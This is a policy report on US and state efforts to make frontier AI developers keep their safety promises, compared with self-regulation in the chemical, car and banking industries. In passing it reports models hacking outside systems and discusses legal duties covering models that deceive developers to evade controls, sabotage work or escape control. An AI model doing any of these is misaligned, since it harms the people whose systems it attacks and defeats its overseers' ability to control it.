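3. **An external auditor.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the system, receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

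The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

These layers would address a weakness in the companies' frameworks. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, and companies generally did badly on governance. A company could set up all four layers without waiting for new research. The EU's Code has similar arrangements, so the accord adds fewer new commitments for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which signed the Code, than for Meta, which refused. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

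The design's weakness is that every report stays inside the company. Suppose a developer cuts its tests from six weeks to two days because a rival is about to release a model. The checking team and the auditor may both object, and the board committee may hear from both. If the directors accept the risk, none of the four layers takes the matter to a regulator or the public.

Executives can also receive warnings and not act on them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sending those warnings to a board committee as well might have helped, but only if directors were willing to overrule management.

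#### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) described it as lacking clear repercussions for companies that do not comply.

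*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026), which appeared before the accord's text was released, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. The published accord contains no penalties. A president can still make life difficult for a company that embarrasses him, so companies may have a stronger incentive to comply than the word "voluntary" suggests. But that incentive depends on what the president cares about. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails.

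The signatories' only statement on later legislation was that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". They named no date or event that would lead to a law, but they committed to the four layers whether or not a law followed.

#### Who wrote it

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea for the pledge came from Zuckerberg. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that it grew out of a conversation with Johnson, who had sat next to him at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the leaders agreed on it. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

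A company that expected to sign the accord wrote the first version. Companies also lobbied over the EU's Code, but independent experts wrote it.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the same lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies can still do business as before. In the EU, by contrast, a developer that refuses to sign the Code still has to comply with the AI Act.

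### What the signatories have done since

A government task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now follows the accord. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's scientific advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology.

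The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, when the task force met the six companies and they agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By the end of | What every company should have |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Its own safety monitoring team, an outside auditor under contract, and a published plan with dates for its technical controls |
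| January 2027 | Basic internal rules for the controls and, if the company can arrange it, a meeting of independent directors about whether it is keeping to the accord |

These dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which were rarely so easy to check. As with the Seoul deadline, journalists can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain why.

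The promise about the directors' meeting is softer than the others. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its word. The dates are also in an odd order, since the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards are due, and the directors may review compliance on the due date itself. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor could find that a company met them without finding that they were any good.

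Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet all its own deadlines before it receives any audit report. As of 6 December, none of the companies' deadlines had passed, so there was no record yet of whether companies would meet them.

### The six questions

The four arrangements differ more in who writes and checks them than in what happens when a company breaks its word.

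| Question | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Review before release, 2026 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The White House and the companies | Governments and companies agree the pledge; each company writes its framework | The administration | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials |
| Who must approve it? | Nobody approves how a company carries it out | Nobody approves the frameworks | The administration | Nobody outside the company approves its controls |
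| Who can change it, and how will others know? | The companies, with no set procedure | Each company can rewrite its framework | The administration, which announced the framework without giving details | The signatories, who meet to discuss standards |
| Who checks compliance, and with what access? | Nobody | Nobody, though anyone can read the frameworks | Government reviewers can examine a model if the company shares it | An auditor that the company hires |
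| What follows a breach? | Criticism | Criticism | The order's review is voluntary, so mainly criticism | Criticism, and "consequences" that nobody has specified |
| What happens to a company that refuses or leaves? | Nothing | Nothing | It can release the model without a review | Nothing |

The weakest answers are in the last two rows. Better checking can partly make up for these weaknesses, because an auditor's findings may embarrass a company into fixing a problem, but only if someone outside the company learns of them. Government reviewers would be harder to ignore than an auditor the company pays, but a developer with something to hide has the most reason to keep its model away from them.

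As with a company's own framework, the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that falsely claimed, for example, that an audit had taken place, but it would be unlikely to act against one that openly withdrew from the accord.

### The case for pledges

The best argument for pledges is speed. The accord went from dinner conversation to signature in about a week. The EU's Code took eight months from its first draft to its final text, and the Commission could not enforce the duties behind it for another year. When models are breaking into outside systems, an auditor hired voluntarily this winter may do more good than one required by law in 2029.

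Pledges can also create common expectations, so that a careful developer loses less ground to its rivals. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. The signatories' regular meetings could produce shared standards, and some people want a permanent body for that purpose. The companies would still have to comply with antitrust law, since a president's approval doesn't by itself exempt competitors from it.

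Finally, a pledge can serve as a first draft of a law. The Seoul commitments led more companies to write frameworks, which gave legislators more examples to draw on. Zuckerberg defended the accord in similar terms, saying the idea was not "that this is the only thing that we will ever do", and Amodei also called it a start.

These arguments are strongest when nobody yet knows what a good rule would look like, and weaker for the accord's main provisions. Banks and other large companies have used internal controls, auditors and board committees for decades, so legislators wouldn't need a trial period to find out whether such arrangements are possible.

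### Do pledges delay laws?

Critics worry that a pledge lets politicians say they have dealt with a problem, which reduces the pressure on legislators to act and lets companies avoid stricter rules by making promises they can abandon. Basu reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the accord as if it had finished the job and said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

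The American record gives this objection some support. In 2023 the companies said they would keep their commitments until regulation arrived. Thirty-eight months later, the White House responded to a summer of security incidents with another voluntary pledge.

It is harder to show that the first pledge caused the delay. The EU and California both passed laws on frontier AI after July 2023, even though many of the companies affected had signed the White House commitments. The Trump administration also had its own reasons to avoid regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A government with that view might have passed no law even if the companies had promised nothing. In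 that case, the accord did little harm and may have done some good.

The objection is stronger when a law is close to passing and a pledge takes away votes the law needs. Governments can guard against this by setting in advance what will happen if a pledge fails, as the EU did when European carmakers promised to cut emissions. The accord has no such provision, but the task force could recommend one, since its 120 days end about two weeks after the companies' last deadline. By then it should know whether all six companies have hired auditors, but it may not know whether the controls work unless it asks for the auditors' findings.

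## What changes when a law binds a developer to its own framework?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The state can sue a developer for breaking commitments that the developer wrote itself.

SB 53 is a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for recommendations. SB 53 follows their report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

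### Who has to comply

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

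Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers. A start-up with few customers but billions from investors could train a frontier model and break these rules without facing a fine under the Act.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

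- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

This is narrower than the EU's Code of Practice. It would not cover a model that manipulated voters, or most models that helped a human hacker who stayed in charge.

### What a large developer must do

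The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The Act sets no level for the thresholds and no standard for the safeguards.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and wait until 31 March to publish the change and the reasons for it. But it would have to publish a report on the model by the release date, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An attentive reader might notice from this report that something had changed.

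Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. A company need not report the theft of its model weights unless someone is killed or injured as a result. It must report a model that deceives the company to get round its controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

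Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual report on incidents.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban does not mention customers, so it could cover a false claim about bioweapons testing that no customer cared about. The Federal Trade Commission would find such a case difficult.

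The Act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. It does not cover reports to journalists. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Employees outside these risk roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

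Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. They apply to a missing or incomplete document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident and a failure to follow the framework. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour, and its maximum fine under the AI Act would be about $300 million. The California Act does not explain how to count violations, so the Attorney General might argue that ten skipped tests are ten violations, but the maximum penalty would still be only $10 million.

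### Enforced self-regulation without the approval

SB 53 contains the first and last steps of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, since companies must write rules and the state can punish a breach. It leaves out the middle step, ratification, so no California official has to read or approve the framework.

The rules on compliance staff are weaker as well. SB 53 requires the company only to describe its governance. A compliance officer whom managers overrule may report to the Attorney General, with legal protection, but doesn't have to. Braithwaite would have made it a crime for the officer to stay silent.

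Unless an agency has to ratify the framework, the company decides how much the law can require of it. But ratification has drawbacks. The agency would need expert staff, who are hard to hire, and revisions would take longer. If approval became a formality, a company could still cite it in its defence.

### A strict promise and a vague one

Suppose one large developer promises to test every model for at least six weeks before release, and another promises "appropriate" testing. A rival is about to launch a competing product, so both hurry.

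| | Strict framework | Vague framework |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | At least six weeks of tests | "Appropriate" tests |
| What the company did | Five weeks of tests | Two days of tests |
| What the Attorney General must prove | That five weeks is less than six | That two days was not appropriate |
| Likely defence | Hardly any | An expert who thinks two days was enough |
| Exposure to a penalty | Up to $1 million | The same in theory, probably nothing in practice |

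The first company tested its model more than seventeen times as long as the second, but it is the one likely to be penalized. It could have avoided the penalty by changing "six" to "five" in its framework before the release and publishing a justification afterwards.

SB 53 rewards vague promises, though the financial reward is small. A company's lawyers may worry more about publicity, and about how victims of a later accident could use a finding that the company broke the law. They would advise the company to promise less whether they were worried about the money or about these other risks.

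Several provisions counter this. The Attorney General can penalise a company for an incomplete framework, so it cannot leave out an awkward topic. It must also summarise its test results for each model, so weak testing may become visible even if the framework permitted it. If the second company told the public that its two days of tests had been "rigorous", the ban on misleading statements might apply. Its safety staff could also report a serious danger to the Attorney General without showing that the company had broken any promise.

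These provisions make weak practices harder to hide, but they don't require companies to promise more. A company that describes a weak approach to all ten topics, follows it and reports on it honestly has complied. The Code of Practice goes further by requiring its signatories to define measurable risk tiers. A signatory that used one framework for both jurisdictions would therefore have to be more specific in California too.

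### Compliance frameworks

Anthropic put its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering the risks of cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go further than the law or differ from it. OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026.

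Keeping a developer's legal document separate from its voluntary one may protect the more ambitious promises. If the state could fine a company for every research goal it missed, the company would stop publishing goals. The legal document can also fill gaps in the voluntary one. For example, Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold.

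But the arrangement also lets a company choose which promises the state can enforce. A developer can keep its most demanding promises in a voluntary document and weaken them later without changing the framework that the Attorney General can enforce. Anthropic's general promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, and the company dropped it in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

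A company may not be able to divide its promises in this way. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Attorney General could argue that Anthropic must comply with both documents. Anthropic could reply that the Act requires one framework and that it has said which document that is. Whatever a court decides, the ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk.

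### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, the non-profit that tracks edits to company policies, made the first prominent allegation of a breach in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against the model itself behaving deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

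OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous, and read it as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect ones.

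The Midas Project could publicise its complaint, but only the Attorney General can sue. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI's defence may well be right, since a company knows what it meant by its own rule. But OpenAI now benefits from the ambiguity of a sentence it wrote. In many contract disputes, courts read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule, and adding one would give developers a reason to write clearly. The case also shows why a lawyer might prefer a vaguer framework, since the Midas Project would have had little to compare the release with if OpenAI had promised only "suitable safeguards".

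### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act close to California's law. Large developers must publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

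The most important difference between the New York and California laws is who will supervise developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White (2026), dates the final version to 27 March 2026 and notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this office will administer the Act and enforce some provisions, while the Attorney General enforces others. California has no equivalent office. Its emergency office collects reports, and its Attorney General has many other laws to enforce. If the New York office read every framework, it could at least identify those that commit developers to nothing. Its rules might also require more detail, although the Act does not make the office approve frameworks in advance.

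### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would add much of what the state laws lack. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) borrows many definitions from SB 53 and keeps the duty to write, publish and comply with a framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

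| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Ten topics, with no minimum standard | Similar topics, plus minimum requirements in regulations |
| Outside checks | The company describes its approach to them | A yearly audit, and continuing assessment of the very largest developers |
| First incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Stolen model weights | Report only if someone dies or suffers injury | Report in every case |
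| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | No provision |

The bill would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its framework. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. That organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

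In the example of the two developers, the auditor would report that the strict company had missed its promise by a week. The verifier would ask whether two days of tests could reveal a catastrophic risk, and could criticise the vague company even if it had kept its promise, so developers would gain much less by promising little.

The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften the findings first. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about the findings, and the verifier would have seven days after that to give an opinion on the company's response. The bill does not directly require the company to follow the verifier's advice, though its regulations must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

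Its standard for "good enough" is generous, because a company need only reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $100 billion, so the model would pass, although few people would accept those odds. The benefits may also go mainly to the company and its customers, while the damage falls on everyone.

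Verifiers also have a reason to keep developers happy, because developers choose them. To counter this, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules and allows verifiers' licences to be revoked. It also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury, so the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences would matter a great deal.

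If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could bring up to ten years in prison. This would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would get a procedure, with written reasons and a court that can review a final order, instead of improvised pressure on one company at a time.

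Even so, the bill leaves out ratification too, since nobody would have to approve a framework before it took effect.

### Would a federal law replace the state ones?

A valid federal statute can preempt, or override, state law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the companies that use AI, and pass general laws that do not single out AI developers.

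Whether SB 53 survives could depend on what "new" means. SB 53 survives if "new" obligations are those a state creates after the federal law, but California could no longer enforce much of it if they are those that go beyond the federal ones. The second reading might also leave a year in which no American law binds a developer to its own framework, because Section 9 has no delayed start but developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks.

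In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the Great American AI Act, an earlier and broader draft from the same two sponsors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it displaced so many state laws. The July bill covers fewer subjects, though its ban has no end date. It also drops the draft's whistleblower protection, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive, because it does not clearly fall into any of the three areas.

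Trahan has since moved further from the original plan. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal 72-hour limit for incident reports would then replace California's 15-day limit. California's ban on misleading statements would probably remain, because the federal ban covers only the reports on individual models and applies only if the developer knew that a statement was inaccurate. Other comparisons would be harder, and somebody would have to decide which rule protects people more.

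The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override parts of state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this, and Broadband Breakfast points out that none of these measures is a statute.

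Legal challenges can still affect a law before a court rules on them. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act in court, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notices. According to EPIC, the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

SB 53 remains in force, and no federal law has displaced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next House, which will have a Democratic majority. By then New York's law will also be in force.

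## What happened in other industries when promises had no law behind them?

Frontier developers have made public safety promises only since 2023, so there has been little time to see whether they keep them. Chemical companies, carmakers, investment banks and newspapers made theirs much earlier, as did American electricity companies, whose reliability rules were voluntary until 2005. Economists have also studied why companies make such promises.

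### Promises as a way to avoid a law

Companies often restrain themselves because they expect a law if they don't. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this using pollution as the example. In the model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, citizens and companies both lobby, and the government sets a standard.

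Suppose a law would be worth €100 million to citizens, but a successful campaign for it would cost them €30 million in time and money, leaving them €70 million better off. The companies can prevent the campaign with a voluntary clean-up worth somewhat more than €70 million to citizens. Exactly €70 million would not be enough, because citizens could accept the clean-up and then campaign for the rest. Citizens do better than if they had campaigned, and the companies save their own lobbying costs and, in this example, clean up less than the law would have required.

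What companies offer voluntarily depends on the cost of campaigning for a law. If a campaign cost more than €100 million, nobody would start one, so the companies would offer nothing. If it cost almost nothing, the companies might have to offer so much that they would prefer to fight the law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that governments can harm consumers by paying for consumers' lobbying.

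The model also assumes that companies cannot undo what they have done, for example because they have built cleaner equipment into their factories. But a company can withdraw a promise on paper, and it has less reason to keep that promise once citizens have called off their campaign.

Some evidence supports the theory. Between 1987 and 1992, American states with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases of seventeen toxic chemicals per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. The model predicts this because organised citizens make the threat of a law more credible. But membership might also be higher in clean states because environmentalists move there. Maxwell and colleagues tried to allow for this by predicting membership from factors such as education and voting, but well-educated states may have cleaner factories for other reasons.

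*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements with companies when political opposition has already blocked anything stronger. This could also describe some of the AI pledges. In that case, the agreements don't prevent a stronger law, but companies have little reason to promise much.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

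In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also hurt the reputation of other chemical companies. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created the Responsible Care programme and made participation a condition of membership.

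The association's roughly 180 members had to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for cutting pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

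Outsiders could still measure the results, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 plants until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved more slowly. After 1990, the rate at which non-members cut emissions each year rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that membership slowed improvement, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were more confident that membership had not sped it up.

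The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so the association could truthfully have reported great progress under Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably contributed little to the reduction.

#### Who chose to join

Comparing members with non-members can also mislead, because companies chose whether to join. The comparison would understate the programme's benefit if more polluting companies joined to protect their reputations, and overstate it if the companies that joined were going to clean up anyway.

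Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow must do that work anyway, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing else has changed there. If the programme works, pollution at the Louisiana plant should fall.

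An early version of the study found that membership did not reduce pollution, and in some calculations it raised the toxicity of air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. The final version, which used data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. That is enough to cancel about four years of reductions at the average rate for all plants.

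The method assumes that nothing Dow learns in New Jersey helps it in Louisiana. If something did, the study would attribute the improvement to Responsible Care, so this weakness cannot explain why the programme looks so bad.

King and Lenox suggest two ways a safety programme could make companies less careful. Membership could act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike, so critics put less pressure on the bad ones. After an accident, a company could also point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

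#### A better record on accidents

Responsible Care may have worked much better against accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three.

Members had more of these accidents than non-members, with 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. But the companies that joined seem to have run more dangerous plants. After correcting for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme reduced members' accidents by 69 percent, to 1.32 per 100 plants from the 4.31 they would have had without it. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

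The larger estimate implies that without the programme, members' plants would have been nearly four times as accident-prone as non-members' plants. It also barely met the loosest commonly used standard of statistical significance, so it is safer to conclude that the programme probably prevented some accidents than to rely on the 69 percent figure.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the two results differ because companies had more financial reason to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. Preventing accidents reduced a company's insurance and liability costs. It often required little more than managers' attention, which Responsible Care encouraged by having chief executives answer to one another at regional meetings. Cutting pollution required expensive equipment, and companies often gained nothing from buying it because the law did not restrict several of the pollutants.

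#### Adding outside auditors

Responsible Care eventually made independent audits compulsory. The association announced the change in 2002, and every member had to pass one by the end of 2007. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, records Andrew King's later comment that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise".

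Later evidence does not support such optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. A similar study of 1,460 plants, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant effect on accidents.

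One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its pollution but did not limit the pollution itself. Certification may also have had little left to add as the law expanded. According to an earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002.

### Cars: the 140-gram promise

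In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was about a quarter below the 1995 average of 185 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009.

This promise was much better than Responsible Care's because it had a numerical target, a deadline, an official test and regular public reports. The European Commission also said that it would propose a law if the carmakers failed. But its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) said only that members "should" reach the target "collectively". No company had a target of its own, so a maker of heavy cars could leave the emissions cuts to its competitors.

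Average CO2 emissions from new EU cars fell steeply in the late 1990s but hardly changed for several years after 2001, according to Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*. An anonymous EU source told the outlet that the 2008 average would be between 145 and 148 grams, and that everyone at the Commission knew this but could not say so. The actual average was higher, at about 154 grams, so the industry had achieved roughly two-thirds of the promised cut.

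The Commission could foresee this from the yearly figures and proposed a law in 2007, before the deadline. The resulting 2009 regulation set a limit of 130 grams for the average new car, which IEEP's *CO2 from passenger cars* (2022) attributes to the failure of the voluntary approach. The European Union (2009) was less critical of the carmakers in the regulation's preamble. It acknowledged progress towards 140 grams but concluded that it would miss its own goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures.

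Under the regulation, each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and paid a penalty for every gram above it. The limit applied to all new cars from 2015, but average emissions had already fallen to about 127 grams by 2013. Emissions fell by about 2.4 grams a year between 1995 and 2008 and by more than 5 grams a year over the next five years.

Fuel prices, taxes and the recession also pushed buyers towards smaller cars, so the law was not the only cause of the improvement. Much of that improvement also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015. A binding limit gives companies a stronger reason to do well on the test as well as to reduce emissions.

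The voluntary promise also had side effects. DieselNet's *EU*, an online guide to the agreements, says the agreements were an important factor in the spread of diesel cars. Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide than petrol cars but more nitrogen oxides, which the promise did not cover.

### Investment banks: supervision by consent

In the United States, no agency had clear legal authority over the parent companies of the big investment banks. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, invited these companies to accept its supervision voluntarily. The five largest agreed: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns.

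The investment banks had good reasons to accept SEC supervision. The programme allowed their European operations to avoid EU oversight, as SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* explains. The banks could also use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their trading businesses needed. In return, SEC staff could inspect each bank's whole corporate group.

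Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 and had to sell itself to a rival. In September, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley then became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve, which left no investment banks in the SEC's voluntary supervision program.

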